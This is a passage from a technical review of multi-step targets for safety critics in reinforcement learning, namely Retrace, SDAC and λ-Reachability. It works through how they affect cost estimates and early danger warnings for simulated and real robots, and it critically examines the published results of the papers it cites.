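A constant error in the critic enters the averaged target multiplied by $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.97$, three quarters of the error remains after one update. If each round adds the same fitting error $\epsilon$ as before, the accumulated error settles at $4\epsilon$, compared with $100\epsilon$ for one-step targets.

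On-policy methods collect fresh runs with the current policy before each update and then discard them. They use the same average in another form, called *generalised advantage estimation*. Their critic predicts the expected discounted cost $V_C(s)$ of a state, without an action. The actor needs to know whether a particular action led to more or less cost than the policy normally incurs from that state, and this difference is the action's *cost advantage*. The method estimates it from one-step prediction errors:

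$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel. For example, in $\delta_t+\gamma\delta_{t+1}$, the first term adds $\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})$ and the second subtracts it, which leaves the two-step target minus $V_C(s_t)$. For any $\lambda$, the whole sum equals the λ-weighted target minus the critic's prediction, $\hat A_t=y^\lambda_t-V_C(s_t)$.

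A constrained method computes one such advantage for reward and another for cost, then shifts the actor towards actions with a high value of $\hat A_R-\nu\hat A_C$. At the settings above, a critic that is 0.5 too low everywhere makes every cost advantage 0.13 too high, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Because the cost advantage measures only differences in cost, setting the multiplier $\nu$ requires a separate estimate of total cost. An on-policy method can get this estimate from its fresh runs.

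### Why old data cause trouble

New runs are hard to collect, especially on a real robot, so off-policy methods store past steps in a *replay buffer* and reuse them. One-step targets work well with stored data because the cost and next state depend only on the stored state and action, and the program draws the next action from the current policy. In a longer target, the behaviour policy chose the later actions, so the later costs reflect a policy that the agent may no longer follow.

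Suppose a robot approaches a line and can accelerate, which costs 1, or brake, which costs nothing. The behaviour policy accelerated with probability 0.8, while the current policy does so with probability 0.1. If the second step of a two-step target falls here, the cost included for that step averages 0.8, while the current policy would incur 0.1 on average.

*Importance weighting* corrects the average by multiplying each outcome by $\pi(a|s)/b(a|s)$, the current policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. Accelerating gets a weight of $0.1/0.8=0.125$ and braking gets $0.9/0.2=4.5$. The weighted average cost is then $0.8\cdot0.125=0.1$, the correct value. Over several steps, however, the weights multiply. Five braking decisions in a row have a combined weight of about 1,845, and that sequence appears in the old data about once in 3,000 runs. The average is still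 correct, but it depends on a few very large terms.

### How Retrace limits the weights

Retrace, a method that Munos and three co-authors introduced in 2016, caps each weight at 1. Its target for a stored run is

$$Q^{\text{ret}}_t=Q_C(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{j-t}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{j}w_k\Big)\Delta_j,\qquad w_k=\lambda\min\Big\{1,\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{b(a_k|s_k)}\Big\},$$

$$\Delta_j=c_j+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s_{j+1},a)\big]-Q_C(s_j,a_j).$$

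Retrace starts from the critic's prediction for the stored action and adds the first error, $\Delta_t$, which gives the ordinary one-step target. Each later error, $\Delta_j$, is the one-step target for a later stored action minus the critic's prediction for that action. Retrace adds these errors too, each scaled down by the weights of all the actions in between. In the example, later errors keep nearly full weight when the robot brakes, because 4.5 is capped at 1. If the robot accelerates, they count for at most an eighth as much.

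Capping an importance weight normally distorts the average. Retrace avoids this because its weights multiply prediction errors rather than costs. Once the critic is correct for the current policy, $\Delta_j$ averages zero after any stored action, whichever policy chose it, so scaling it down doesn't move the fixed point. The caps therefore affect how much of the observed run the target uses, but not the values the critic converges to, at least if the critic can represent the correct values.

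How much of the run the target uses depends on the *overlap* of the two policies, $m=\sum_a\min\{\pi(a|s),b(a|s)\}$. The overlap is 1 for identical policies and $0.1+0.2=0.3$ in the example. The average weight per step is $\lambda m$, so if the overlap is the same everywhere, the target uses about $1/(1-\lambda m)$ observed steps, ignoring discounting.

| Overlap of the policies | Effective steps, λ = 0.97 | Effective steps, λ = 1 |
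|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 | whole run |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When the policies differ greatly, Retrace is close to a one-step update, and the critic's errors again feed back into its own targets. Even a small difference is enough to lose most of the horizon. Robot policies commonly draw actions from a normal distribution, and moving its mean by a quarter of a standard deviation lowers the overlap to 0.9. On a robot with 12 independently controlled joints, moving the mean for every joint by 0.07 standard deviations has the same effect. Retrace with a nominal $\lambda$ of 0.97 may therefore use a much shorter target than that value suggests, unless the buffer holds only recent data.

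### Retrace for costs, from 2019 to SafeTAC

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, used Retrace to learn both reward and cost critics from a replay buffer. They set $\lambda=1$ and cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps, using the critic's prediction for the rest. In a reversal of the usual problem, their policy must minimise a cost, such as electrical power, while keeping task reward, such as walking speed, above a minimum. An error in the cost critic therefore wastes energy, while an error in the reward critic can break the constraint, because that critic's predictions are used to update the multiplier. They say any other policy evaluation method could replace Retrace.

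*SafeTAC* directly tests the longer target in safe Tsallis actor-critic, an algorithm for robot navigation. Kim, Heo and Oh argue that low bias matters more for costs than for rewards because the limit is a fixed number. A biased estimate can make a safe policy appear to exceed the limit, or an unsafe one appear to meet it, and so push the next update in the wrong direction. To account for bad outcomes as well as average ones, SafeTAC limits the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, which it approximates by the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It therefore trains one critic for the mean and another for the variance, both with Retrace targets.

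They compared $\lambda=0.97$ with $\lambda=0$ on a simple simulated robot that steers to a series of goals past hazardous areas.

| | λ = 0.97 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10.11 | −0.02 |
| Total violations in training | 119,000 | 180,000 |
| Final violation rate | 0.008 | 0.026 |

The score is total reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so it partly repeats the other rows. But violations alone can't make a score negative, so the negative score with one-step targets suggests that the robot made almost no progress towards its goals. The longer target improved both task performance and safety, so the safety gain didn't simply come from giving up reward. The comparison covers one task and only two values of $\lambda$, so a moderate value such as 0.5 might have done as well.

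The Retrace targets were also not enough by themselves. SafeTAC normally uses a *trust-region* update, which limits how much the policy can change at once. When Kim and colleagues replaced this update with a Lagrange multiplier and kept the Retrace targets, violations stayed at 118,000, but the score fell to −0.15.

### SDAC: a multi-step target for the whole distribution of costs

SafeTAC's two critics estimate the mean and variance of the total cost. A later algorithm from the same laboratory, the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), learns the distribution itself. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023), SDAC's critic outputs 25 equally likely values of the discounted total cost for each state and action. SDAC then computes the mean and standard deviation from these values. At a risk level of $\alpha=0.25$,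 the constraint limits the mean plus 1.27 standard deviations, while at $\alpha=1$ it limits only the mean.

The target for such a critic has to be a distribution too. The program builds it backwards along a stored run. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the combined target from the step after, multiplies every value in it by $\gamma$, and adds the cost observed now.
2. It makes a one-step target from the critic's 25 values for the next state and an action from the current policy.
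3. It merges the two sets of values, giving weight $1-\lambda$ to the one-step set and a weight based on $\lambda\,\pi/b$ to the longer one.
4. It sorts the merged values, adds up their weights, and reads off 50 equally spaced quantiles. These 50 values are the target for this step, and they go into the calculation for the step before.

The last step keeps memory use constant, since the merged set would otherwise grow with the length of the run. Merging also keeps large costs in the distribution. If the one-step target is always 0 and the longer target is 0 or 10 with equal probability, an equal mixture has a 25% chance of 10. Averaging the targets' means would give 2.5, which doesn't show that a cost of 10 is possible.

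Unlike Retrace, SDAC doesn't cap the policy ratios. Kim and colleagues prove that their update converges to the correct distribution for a finite problem. Their theorem averages over all runs before rescaling the weights to sum to 1, but the published pseudocode rescales them separately for each stored run, which weakens the correction considerably. With $\lambda=0.97$ and the accelerating robot's ratio of 0.125, the longer part of the target gets a weight of 0.121 and the one-step part gets 0.03. After rescaling, 80% of the target still comes from a path that the current policy would seldom take. Under Retrace, that path would count for 12%. The difference matters less if the buffer is short and the policy changes slowly. SDAC's trust region keeps individual policy changes small.

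A small experiment with two states and random rewards tested how $\lambda$ affects accuracy, measured as the distance between the learned and true distributions. The standard deviation of recent distances is in brackets.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 iterations | 4.81 (0.17) | 4.62 (0.19) | 4.14 (0.46) | 2.89 (0.77) |
| After 25 iterations | 2.84 (0.07) | 2.06 (0.07) | 0.92 (0.02) | 1.11 (0.48) |

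Kim and colleagues interpret these numbers as a tradeoff between bias and variance, and the noise at $\lambda=1$ fits that interpretation. But the one-step critic was still improving at the end, from 3.13 at iteration 20 to 2.84 at iteration 25, so much of its distance probably came from information spreading slowly through one-step updates. The experiment also used rewards that occur at every step, so it doesn't test the rare, large costs that make long targets noisy.

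### What SDAC's headline figures owe to the target

In one experiment, the second-best method needed 1.93 times as many steps as SDAC to satisfy all constraints. In another, the second-best method committed 1.78 times as many violations as SDAC.

The figure of 1.93 is an average over three simulated walking robots, each with three constraints: keep the body level, keep it high enough, and lift the feet on schedule. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in these tests to focus on how the methods handle several constraints at once. SDAC has a separate mechanism for that. When no small policy change satisfies every constraint, it looks for one direction that reduces all the violations together, while the simpler approach works on one constraint at a time. On the two-legged robot Cassie, the joint method satisfied all the constraints sooner than the simpler one. The joint method probably accounts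 for a good part of the 1.93.

The figure of 1.78 comes from four navigation tasks with a single constraint and $\alpha=0.25$, so handling several constraints can't explain it. The ablation over $\lambda$ used one of these tasks, in which a simple robot steers to goals. As $\lambda$ rose, both violations and the score fell. The paper attributes the fall in violations to lower bias in the cost estimate and the lower score to higher variance. The evidence consists of training curves, with no figure for how much the target contributed to the 1.78. A critic that overestimated cost would also produce fewer violations and a lower score, so the curves don't prove that bias fell. Comparing the critic's predictions with the costs that followed would have distinguished the two explanations.

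Another ablation makes it even less clear which of SDAC's changes deserve the credit. It starts from OffTRC, an earlier algorithm by two of the same researchers, and adds SDAC's other changes one at a time. Adding only the distributional critic gave scores close to full SDAC, but the cost settled above the limit. Adding only critics that take the action as an input, in place of advantages, brought the cost down quickly but gave the lowest score. The paper attributes the safety to the action-based critics and the reward to the distributional critics. Yet its conclusion section credits the distributional critics and their low-bias targets with stable constraint satisfaction. According to the SafeTAC paper, which extended OffTRC's formulas, OffTRC already used Retrace, so SDAC's advantage over it can't come simply from replacing one-step targets with longer ones.

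### Critics trained on imagined runs

A program can avoid the mismatch between old and current policies by generating new runs with a learned model of the environment. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) does this for two video games. Its model starts from a stored observation and simulates 15 steps under the current task policy. Because the current policy chooses every action, no policy ratios are needed, but any error in the model affects the costs in these runs.

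Two safety critics learn from these runs, with $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.999$. Wherever the λ-weighted target uses a prediction, the program takes the lower of the two critics' values. As in SQRL, a predicted violation ends the sum, so the true value never exceeds the cost $C$ of one violation. Goodall and Belardinelli chose the lower prediction to avoid overestimating costs and making the agent overcautious, but for a cost critic this choice tends to underestimate danger. The short imagined runs do little to correct this, because at $\gamma=0.999$ a 15-step target in a harmless stretch retains more than 98% of a constant critic error.

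A *shield* decides at every step whether the task policy may act. The program simulates 512 runs from the current state and counts a run as safe if its simulated cost, plus the critics' prediction for its last state, stays below $\gamma^{29}C\approx0.97C$. If fewer than 99% of the runs are safe, a backup policy takes over. The backup policy learns to minimise cost using the λ-weighted target minus its critic's prediction, the same quantity as in generalised advantage estimation.

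A run with no imagined violation fails the test only if both critics predict at least 97% of the maximum cost for its last state. The critics can therefore detect an unavoidable failure beyond the 15 imagined steps, such as the one at the end of the corridor, but a run that ends in a state with a 50% chance of failure still passes.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
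|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest, while the best score rose in one game and fell in the other. Goodall and Belardinelli call these results preliminary, and each comes from a single training run. The comparison also switches the whole shield on or off, including the model's look-ahead and the backup policy, so it can't isolate the effect of the multi-step critics.

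## How do multi-step updates work when safety means the worst future moment?

A multi-step target for total cost adds up the observed costs. For the worst-moment value, the obvious counterpart takes the highest danger signal observed over $n$ steps and compares it with the critic's prediction for the state at the end:

$$y_t^{(n)}=\max\{\ell_t,\ \ell_{t+1},\ \dots,\ \ell_{t+n-1},\ V(s_{t+n})\}.$$

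A failure 30 steps ahead enters this target at full size whenever $n$ is larger than 30. But the formula has the same defect that made a discount necessary in the one-step case. On the loop of harmless states, where every signal is −1 and the untrained critic predicts 3, the maximum is 3 for every $n$. Increasing $n$ can't remove this false alarm, because adding low signals doesn't lower a maximum that includes the critic's high prediction.

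One solution is to keep the discounted one-step update and apply it repeatedly along an observed run. Akametalu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that methods such as TD(λ) could be adapted to their discounted worst-moment value, but left this for future work. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for tasks with a target to reach. It starts from the critic's prediction for the last observed state, applies one discounted update per step backwards through the run, and averages the results for runs of different lengths, with weights that depend on $\lambda$.

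This speeds up learning but doesn't change what the critic learns. If one discounted update leaves a value function unchanged, ten in a row do too, so the fixed point is the same. In the corridor, where every action leads one step closer to a certain failure, a critic trained on such targets with the 2019 discounted equation and $\gamma=0.99$ would still warn only 68 steps ahead.

### Dropping the prediction at random

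λ-Reachability, which Chen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, leaves the observed signals undiscounted and sometimes ignores the critic's prediction. To build a target for a recorded state $s_t$, the program does the following:

1. It draws a number of steps $n$ from a geometric distribution, in which each $n\ge1$ has probability $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$.
2. It takes the highest danger signal over those steps, $m_n=\max\{\ell_t,\dots,\ell_{t+n-1}\}$.
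3. With probability $\delta^n$, it also looks up the critic's prediction for $s_{t+n}$ and keeps whichever is higher. Otherwise $m_n$ is the target.

The average number of observed steps is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 at $\lambda=0.99$. The second parameter, $\delta$, lies between 0 and 1, so a prediction further along the run counts less often. Averaged over both random draws, the update is

$$(TV)(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_n\big[\delta^n\max\{m_n,V(s_{t+n})\}+(1-\delta^n)\,m_n\big].$$

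Suppose the agent is 20 steps from the end of the corridor and both parameters are 0.99. If the program draws $n=35$, the observed signals include the failure, so the target is +1 whatever the critic predicts. About 82% of draws are long enough to include the failure. If the program draws $n=8$, all eight signals are −1, and the critic's prediction for the cell 12 steps from failure counts with probability 0.92. If the critic initially predicts −2 everywhere, its value for the agent's cell rises to about 0.64 after one sweep of updates. With one-step updates, the warning takes 20 sweeps to reach that cell.

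To see why the update is a contraction, take two critics that differ by at most $g$ at any state, and use the same random draws for both. If the program ignores the prediction, their targets are identical. If it uses the prediction, each target is the maximum of the same observed signals and one prediction, so the targets differ by at most $g$. The average gap for a given $n$ is therefore at most $\delta^n g$. The published proof stops at the average of $\delta^n$, but the geometric series has a simple sum:

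$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^n]=\sum_{n\ge1}(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}\delta^n=\frac{\delta(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\delta}.$$

With both parameters at 0.99, as in the main experiments, this factor is about 0.50, so each sweep roughly halves the largest possible gap. The false alarm of 3 on the loop drops to 0.99 after one sweep and to −0.01 after two, whereas a one-step update with $\gamma=0.99$ takes 138 sweeps to remove it.

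At $\lambda=0$, the program always draws $n=1$, and the average target becomes

$$(1-\delta)\,\ell_t+\delta\max\{\ell_t,V(s_{t+1})\}.$$

This is the discounted one-step equation of 2019 with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues instead remark that their target at $\lambda=0$ amounts to the one-step baseline with $\gamma=1$. That would be true only at $\delta=1$, where the contraction proof no longer works. Their experiments used $\delta=0.99$, so the version with $\lambda=0$ was an ordinary discounted critic with $\gamma=0.99$ and slightly noisier targets. (The program could avoid that extra noise by mixing the two possible targets with weights $\delta^n$ and $1-\delta^n$ instead of choosing one at random.)

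### The corridor again

The paper doesn't include the corridor example, but its equation is enough to work out the answer. The danger signal is −1 before the failure and +1 at it, so the value at $k$ steps from failure is $2p_k-1$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the failure gets into the target, either directly or through a chain of predictions. The program observes the failure directly if $n>k$, which has probability $\lambda^k$. Otherwise it relies on the value at $k-n$ steps from failure, and only with probability $\delta^n$:

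$$p_k=\lambda^k+\sum_{n=1}^{k}(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}\delta^n\,p_{k-n},\qquad p_0=1.$$

When the parameters differ, the solution is

$$p_k=\frac{\lambda^{k+1}(1-\delta)-\delta^{k+1}(1-\lambda)}{\lambda-\delta}.$$

When both equal 0.99, it simplifies to $p_k=0.99^k(1+0.01k)$, so the critic's value is $2(0.99^k)(1+0.01k)-1$.

| Steps to failure | One-step value, γ = 0.99 | λ-Reachability value, λ = δ = 0.99 |
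|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 68 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 166 | −0.62 | 0.003 |
| 300 | −0.90 | −0.61 |

λ-Reachability warns 166 steps ahead, compared with 68 for the one-step critic. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, that is 3.3 seconds instead of 1.4. A one-step critic with $\gamma=0.996$ would warn about as early, but it would need 346 sweeps to clear the false alarm on the loop. The next table varies $\lambda$ and keeps $\delta$ at 0.99.

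| λ | Average observed steps | Contraction factor | Steps of warning in the corridor | Sweeps to clear the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 | 69 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.83 | 89 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 166 | 2 |

Swapping $\lambda$ and $\delta$ leaves $p_k$ unchanged, so in the corridor both matter equally for accuracy. Both also appear in the contraction factor. Their roles are therefore less separate than Chen and colleagues describe, with $\lambda$ controlling accuracy and $\delta$ keeping training stable. The method does remove the one-step equation's conflict between accuracy and stability, since raising $\lambda$ improves both.

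With multi-step updates, the program needs long, unbroken runs, and each target depends more on chance events in a single run. The program draws $n$ only from values up to 200, or up to the number of steps left in the run if that is smaller. Even when 200 more steps are available, this limit lowers the average number of observed steps at $\lambda=0.99$ from 100 to 69, and the warning distance in the corridor from 166 steps to 138.

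Long targets also copy fewer of the critic's errors. In the earlier example, a network wrongly rated the cell 5 steps from failure as harmless, and one-step updates passed 86% of that error to the cell 20 steps from failure. Under λ-Reachability (without the cap), a chain of predictions starting 20 steps from failure stops at the misjudged cell only 1% of the time, so less than 1% of the error gets through. The chain would be more likely to stop at a misjudged state if the error covered a whole region of similar states.

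### The remaining error is towards too little danger

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the fixed point is still lower than the true worst-moment value. To see why, suppose the critic's predictions already equal the true value $V^\pi$ in every state. When the program uses the prediction, the target is correct, because the worst moment of a run is either among the first $n$ signals or after them. When the program ignores the prediction, the target is only the worst of the first $n$ signals, which can't be higher than the worst signal of the whole run. The average target is therefore at or below $V^\pi$.

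Further updates can't undo this. Lowering some of the critic's predictions never raises a target, so a second update gives values no higher than the first, and the sequence descends to the fixed point. The fixed point also can't be lower than the average of the observed maxima, since every target contains its own $m_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_n[m_n]\ \le\ V_{\lambda,\delta}(s_t)\ \le\ V^\pi(s_t).$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the observed stretch covers more of the run, and the lower bound rises to the upper one. Chen and colleagues use this argument to show that their method recovers the true value in the limit. By the same argument, a perfectly trained critic never overstates danger but sometimes understates it for any $\lambda$ usable in practice. A filter that relies on the sign of the value will therefore let some doomed states pass. The one-step equation has the same bias because it is the case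 $\lambda=0$.

Two choices in the training program make the critic more likely to underestimate danger. The critic starts at −2 everywhere, below the lowest possible signal, and the targets use the lower of two critics' predictions. Both choices guard against false alarms, which taking a maximum would otherwise copy from state to state. The paper calls these choices conservative, but they are the opposite in the sense used here. A neural network can still err in either direction, and the proof does not cover that error.

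The proofs assume that each state has one future under the policy. Random transitions change the quantity that the critic learns.

### Tests on a simulated humanoid

Chen and colleagues tested their critics on the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. They trained a simulated G1 with 37 joints to follow speed commands, then froze the policy. For each task, they ran 2,048 simulated copies of the robot for 1,000 steps each, recording about two million states. At the start of each episode, a random event pushed the robot towards danger.

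In the first two tasks, the robot had to keep its balance on flat ground or on slopes and stairs. The danger signal was the larger of two terms, one for the robot's body height and one for its tilt. A robot standing upright scored −1, one tilted by 45 degrees scored 0, and one lying flat would score about +1. In the third task, the simulator also threw a light ball at the robot every 3 to 5 seconds, and the signal jumped to +1 if the ball hit.

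Every recorded state got two labels based on the rest of its run. The first is the highest danger signal that followed. The second is whether a violation occurred in that state or later. If one did, the state is doomed under this policy, even if a better policy could have prevented the violation. The first number in each table cell is the critic's warning time, measured from its first alarm to the first violation and given as a share of the longest warning possible. The second is the share of doomed states, including those already in violation, that the critic rated as safe.

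| Critic | Flat ground | Rough ground | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98%, 0.21% | 97.9%, 6.5% | 99.4%, 6.1% |
| λ = 0.95 | 99.97%, 0.38% | 96.4%, 9.2% | 98.6%, 9.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.5%, 31.9% | 52.4%, 45.5% | 44.8%, 48.0% |
| λ = 0 | 26.4%, 47.4% | 22.0%, 60.2% | 23.9%, 59.6% |
| One-step baseline | 22.1%, 49.3% | 21.9%, 59.7% | 22.6%, 60.5% |
| Trained directly on the labels | 99.99%, 0.09% | 99.4%, 2.7% | 99.7%, 2.1% |

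On flat ground, the one-step baseline gave 22% of the possible warning time and missed 49% of doomed states. λ-Reachability gave almost all of the possible warning time and missed about 0.2% of doomed states. With $\lambda=0$, it did about as well as the baseline, as expected if the two are the same method with $\gamma=0.99$.

The paper calls the second measure a false positive rate, although it counts missed danger, and gives no separate rate for false alarms. A critic that flagged every state as unsafe would score perfectly on both measures in the table, so they aren't enough on their own. Training curves show that λ-Reachability's overall accuracy at separating safe states from doomed ones approached that of the critic trained on the labels, which makes constant false alarms very unlikely.

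The paper's third measure, the mean squared error of the predicted value, is less reassuring. In the ball task, it was 0.13 for the critic that missed 6% of doomed states and 0.18 for the one that missed 60%. Since so many more missed dangers came with an increase of only 0.05, a critic could also raise a fair number of false alarms without a much larger error.

### Would the one-step critic catch up?

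Each simulated critic got only 2,000 training updates, and the details of those updates put the one-step baseline at a severe disadvantage. Its targets used a delayed copy of the critic, which moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every ten updates. The copy therefore needed about 200 updates to follow most of a change. A one-step warning has to pass through the copy once for every step it travels back, so 2,000 updates leave time for roughly ten steps. (This is an estimate, and a neural network may carry a warning further by treating similar states alike.)

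The measured results fit that estimate. The balls started 2 to 5 metres away at 3 to 6 metres a second, so a throw lasted between about a third of a second and 1.7 seconds. At 50 decisions a second, that is 17 to 83 steps, typically about 40. Ten steps is a quarter of the possible warning in a 40-step throw, close to the baseline's 23%. All the critics began by predicting that every state was safe, so they would miss any doomed state that no warning had reached yet.

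The ablations also support this. In the corridor, fully trained critics with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$ warn 68 and 69 steps ahead. On flat ground, the two settings scored 26% and 57%. The difference between the trained critics is far too small to explain this gap, but at $\lambda=0.5$ each update carries a warning about twice as far back.

So a one-step critic with $\gamma=0.99$ would probably do much better if training continued. Once trained, it should warn 68 steps before a ball hits, which covers most throws, though spreading the warning that far would take something like 14,000 updates at the same pace. Chen and colleagues' simulated results show that one-step updates spread warnings of distant violations slowly, which is a real drawback. The results don't support their stronger conclusion that one-step updates can't spread these warnings reliably, because slow learning isn't evidence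 about what the critic would eventually learn.

The critics for the real robot had 10,000 updates, which should have been enough for about 50 steps. The baseline reached 62% of the possible warning time in the balance task but only 14% with thrown balls, which counts against the idea that it only needs more training. However, these tests also involved moving from simulation to reality, and the baseline's $\gamma$ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, so it had the long horizon only towards the end. (The paper's main text instead gives a schedule from 0.5 to 1.) A training curve that continued until the one-step critic stopped improving, with $\gamma$ held at 0.99, would settle whether more training is enough.

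### What finite runs can establish

The worst-moment value depends on the whole future, but every recorded episode ends. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe, and they acknowledge that this may be false and could bias the labels. For example, a robot that is already toppling when the episode ends gets the label "safe".

The assumption seems reasonable for falls on flat ground. A pushed robot either recovers or falls within a few seconds, so the wrong labels would be concentrated near the ends of episodes. The assumption is weaker for thrown balls, because the next ball may hit a robot that avoided the last one, and the current state doesn't show where that ball will come from. In practice, the labels indicate whether a particular push or ball will lead to a violation, which is useful to know but narrower than whether the robot will ever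 fail.

The comparison in the last row of the results table also uses these labels. Its critic is trained directly on the highest signal in the rest of the run, which is the Monte Carlo target. Chen and colleagues call this critic a "miracle baseline" because they consider it hard, outside a controlled experiment, to cut a run into episodes that show how each danger ended. It missed fewer doomed states than λ-Reachability in all three simulated tasks, including 2.1% compared with 6.1% in the ball task.

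The conditions here favoured Monte Carlo targets. One fixed policy produced all the data, the episodes were long enough to show the outcome, and the simulator could produce as many of them as necessary, so a critic could be trained without using its own predictions. At $\lambda=0.99$, λ-Reachability also makes little use of those predictions, and it gets nearly the same result. It should outperform Monte Carlo when runs stop before the danger resolves, because it can use the critic's prediction at the end of the run. Cutting the recorded runs into short pieces would have tested this, but all the published comparisons use data on which Monte Carlo works well.

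### On the real robot

The hardware tests applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of a real G1 robot with 29 joints. People pushed the robot in the balance task and threw balls at it in the collision task, while a camera system tracked the robot and the ball. The table uses the same two measures as before.

| Critic | Balance | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 80.9%, 20.3% | 73.6%, 30.5% |
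| λ = 0.95 | 82.2%, 20.3% | 72.1%, 31.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84.3%, 18.8% | 48.8%, 48.4% |
| λ = 0 | 74.3%, 31.8% | 41.3%, 54.0% |
| One-step baseline | 62.1%, 45.2% | 13.5%, 72.2% |
| Trained directly on the labels | 84.4%, 19.9% | 79.6%, 23.2% |

λ-Reachability's lead in warning time shrank from 78 percentage points to 19 in the balance task, and from 77 to 60 in the ball task. Even the critic trained on the labels fell from nearly 100% to 84% and 80%. Much of the loss therefore comes from applying a simulated critic to a real robot, and a better target can't do much about it.

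In the balance task, $\lambda=0.5$ gave earlier warnings than the other λ-Reachability versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long-horizon critic depends on a predictable future, and that noisy joint sensors make prediction difficult, whereas the tracked ball follows a smooth path. This is plausible, but the standard deviation for $\lambda=0.5$ was 12 percentage points, several times its lead over $\lambda=0.99$, and $\lambda=0.99$ had the smaller value error. All the critics came from a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the order would change if training were repeated.

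A more serious problem with the baseline comparison is that, for the hardware tests, λ-Reachability's training included three penalties that the baseline lacked. One penalised the critic for predicting the wrong sign. If the correct sign came from the labels, as seems likely, even the version with $\lambda=0$ learned from the outcome of the whole run.

This would explain why $\lambda=0$ and the baseline were nearly equal in simulation, where the program switched the extra penalties off, but far apart on the real robot. In the ball task, $\lambda=0$ beat the baseline by 28 points. Both use one-step targets, so those 28 points of λ-Reachability's total lead of 60 can't come from looking further ahead. In the balance task, the same is true of 12 of the 19 points. The extra penalties, the second critic, and the baseline's rising $\gamma$ are all possible causes. Comparing $\lambda=0$ with $\lambda=0.99$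 is a fairer test of the horizon, and they differ by 32 points in the ball task but only 7 in the balance task.

### From rating a policy to training one

The policy stayed fixed in all of these experiments. The critic only rated recordings, and no alarm made the robot brake or hand over to a backup, so the tests don't show whether the extra warning would have prevented any falls. λ-Reachability marks the states from which one particular policy stays safe. These may be only part of the viable set, although CMU's *Humanoid Robots*, a page by the laboratory behind the method, describes it as a way to characterise states from which safe behaviour remains possible.

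Chen and colleagues say their targets could replace those in standard training methods, including ones that reuse old data. Their critic rates states, but a filter or an actor that compares actions would also need either a value for each action or a model that predicts the next state. Reusing old data would require a correction too, which is harder because a 100-step maximum includes whatever the behaviour policy did later in the run. Retrace corrects sums by reducing the weight of individual prediction errors, but a maximum doesn't split into a sum of such errors, and λ-Reachability has no correction of its own. Collecting fresh runs before each update avoids this problem.

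*CMP* (2026), a method for robots that walk and handle objects, trains policies with related targets and predates λ-Reachability by two months. It uses a safe-or-unsafe signal instead of a graded one, and averages targets of different lengths with $\lambda=0.8$, or five steps on average. According to its appendix, a $\lambda$ near 0 slows the spread of failure signals, while longer targets shift the estimate from what the best policy could achieve towards what the current policy does, which raises the predicted danger. This shift is opposite in direction to the bias in λ-Reachability's fixed point. It arises because the two critics estimate different quantities, and it does not occur in λ-Reachability, which evaluates the current policy from the start.

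The one-step equation hasn't disappeared either. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), from September, still trains its safety critic with the discounted one-step update of 2019.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the discount by giving the task a fixed end. At the final time step, the worst signal still to come is the current one, so the correct value is known. Training starts from that step and works backwards in blocks of time. After finishing each block, the program freezes its values and uses them as the starting point for the block before it. The false alarm on the loop can't persist, because every chain of predictions eventually reaches a known value.

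Half of their targets are computed one step ahead, using actions that are close to the best available according to the critic. The other half are computed by following the learned policy for a random number of steps, drawn from a geometrically decaying distribution, and taking the more dangerous of the worst signal observed and the critic's prediction at the end. Each kind of target helps offset the other's errors. Following an imperfect policy for many steps makes a state look worse than it would be under the best policy, while one-step targets pass on the critic's errors.

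Before freezing a block, Feng and colleagues run the learned policy from stored states to the end of the block and also train the critic on the results. They give extra weight to states that the critic rated as safe but that turned out to be unsafe in the run. The method learned safety values for problems with up to 80 dimensions. It also produced a safety filter for a model racing car. The filter takes more than 16,000 input values and, after training in simulation, avoided collisions on a physical car.

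## Do multi-step estimates make a policy more cautious or less?

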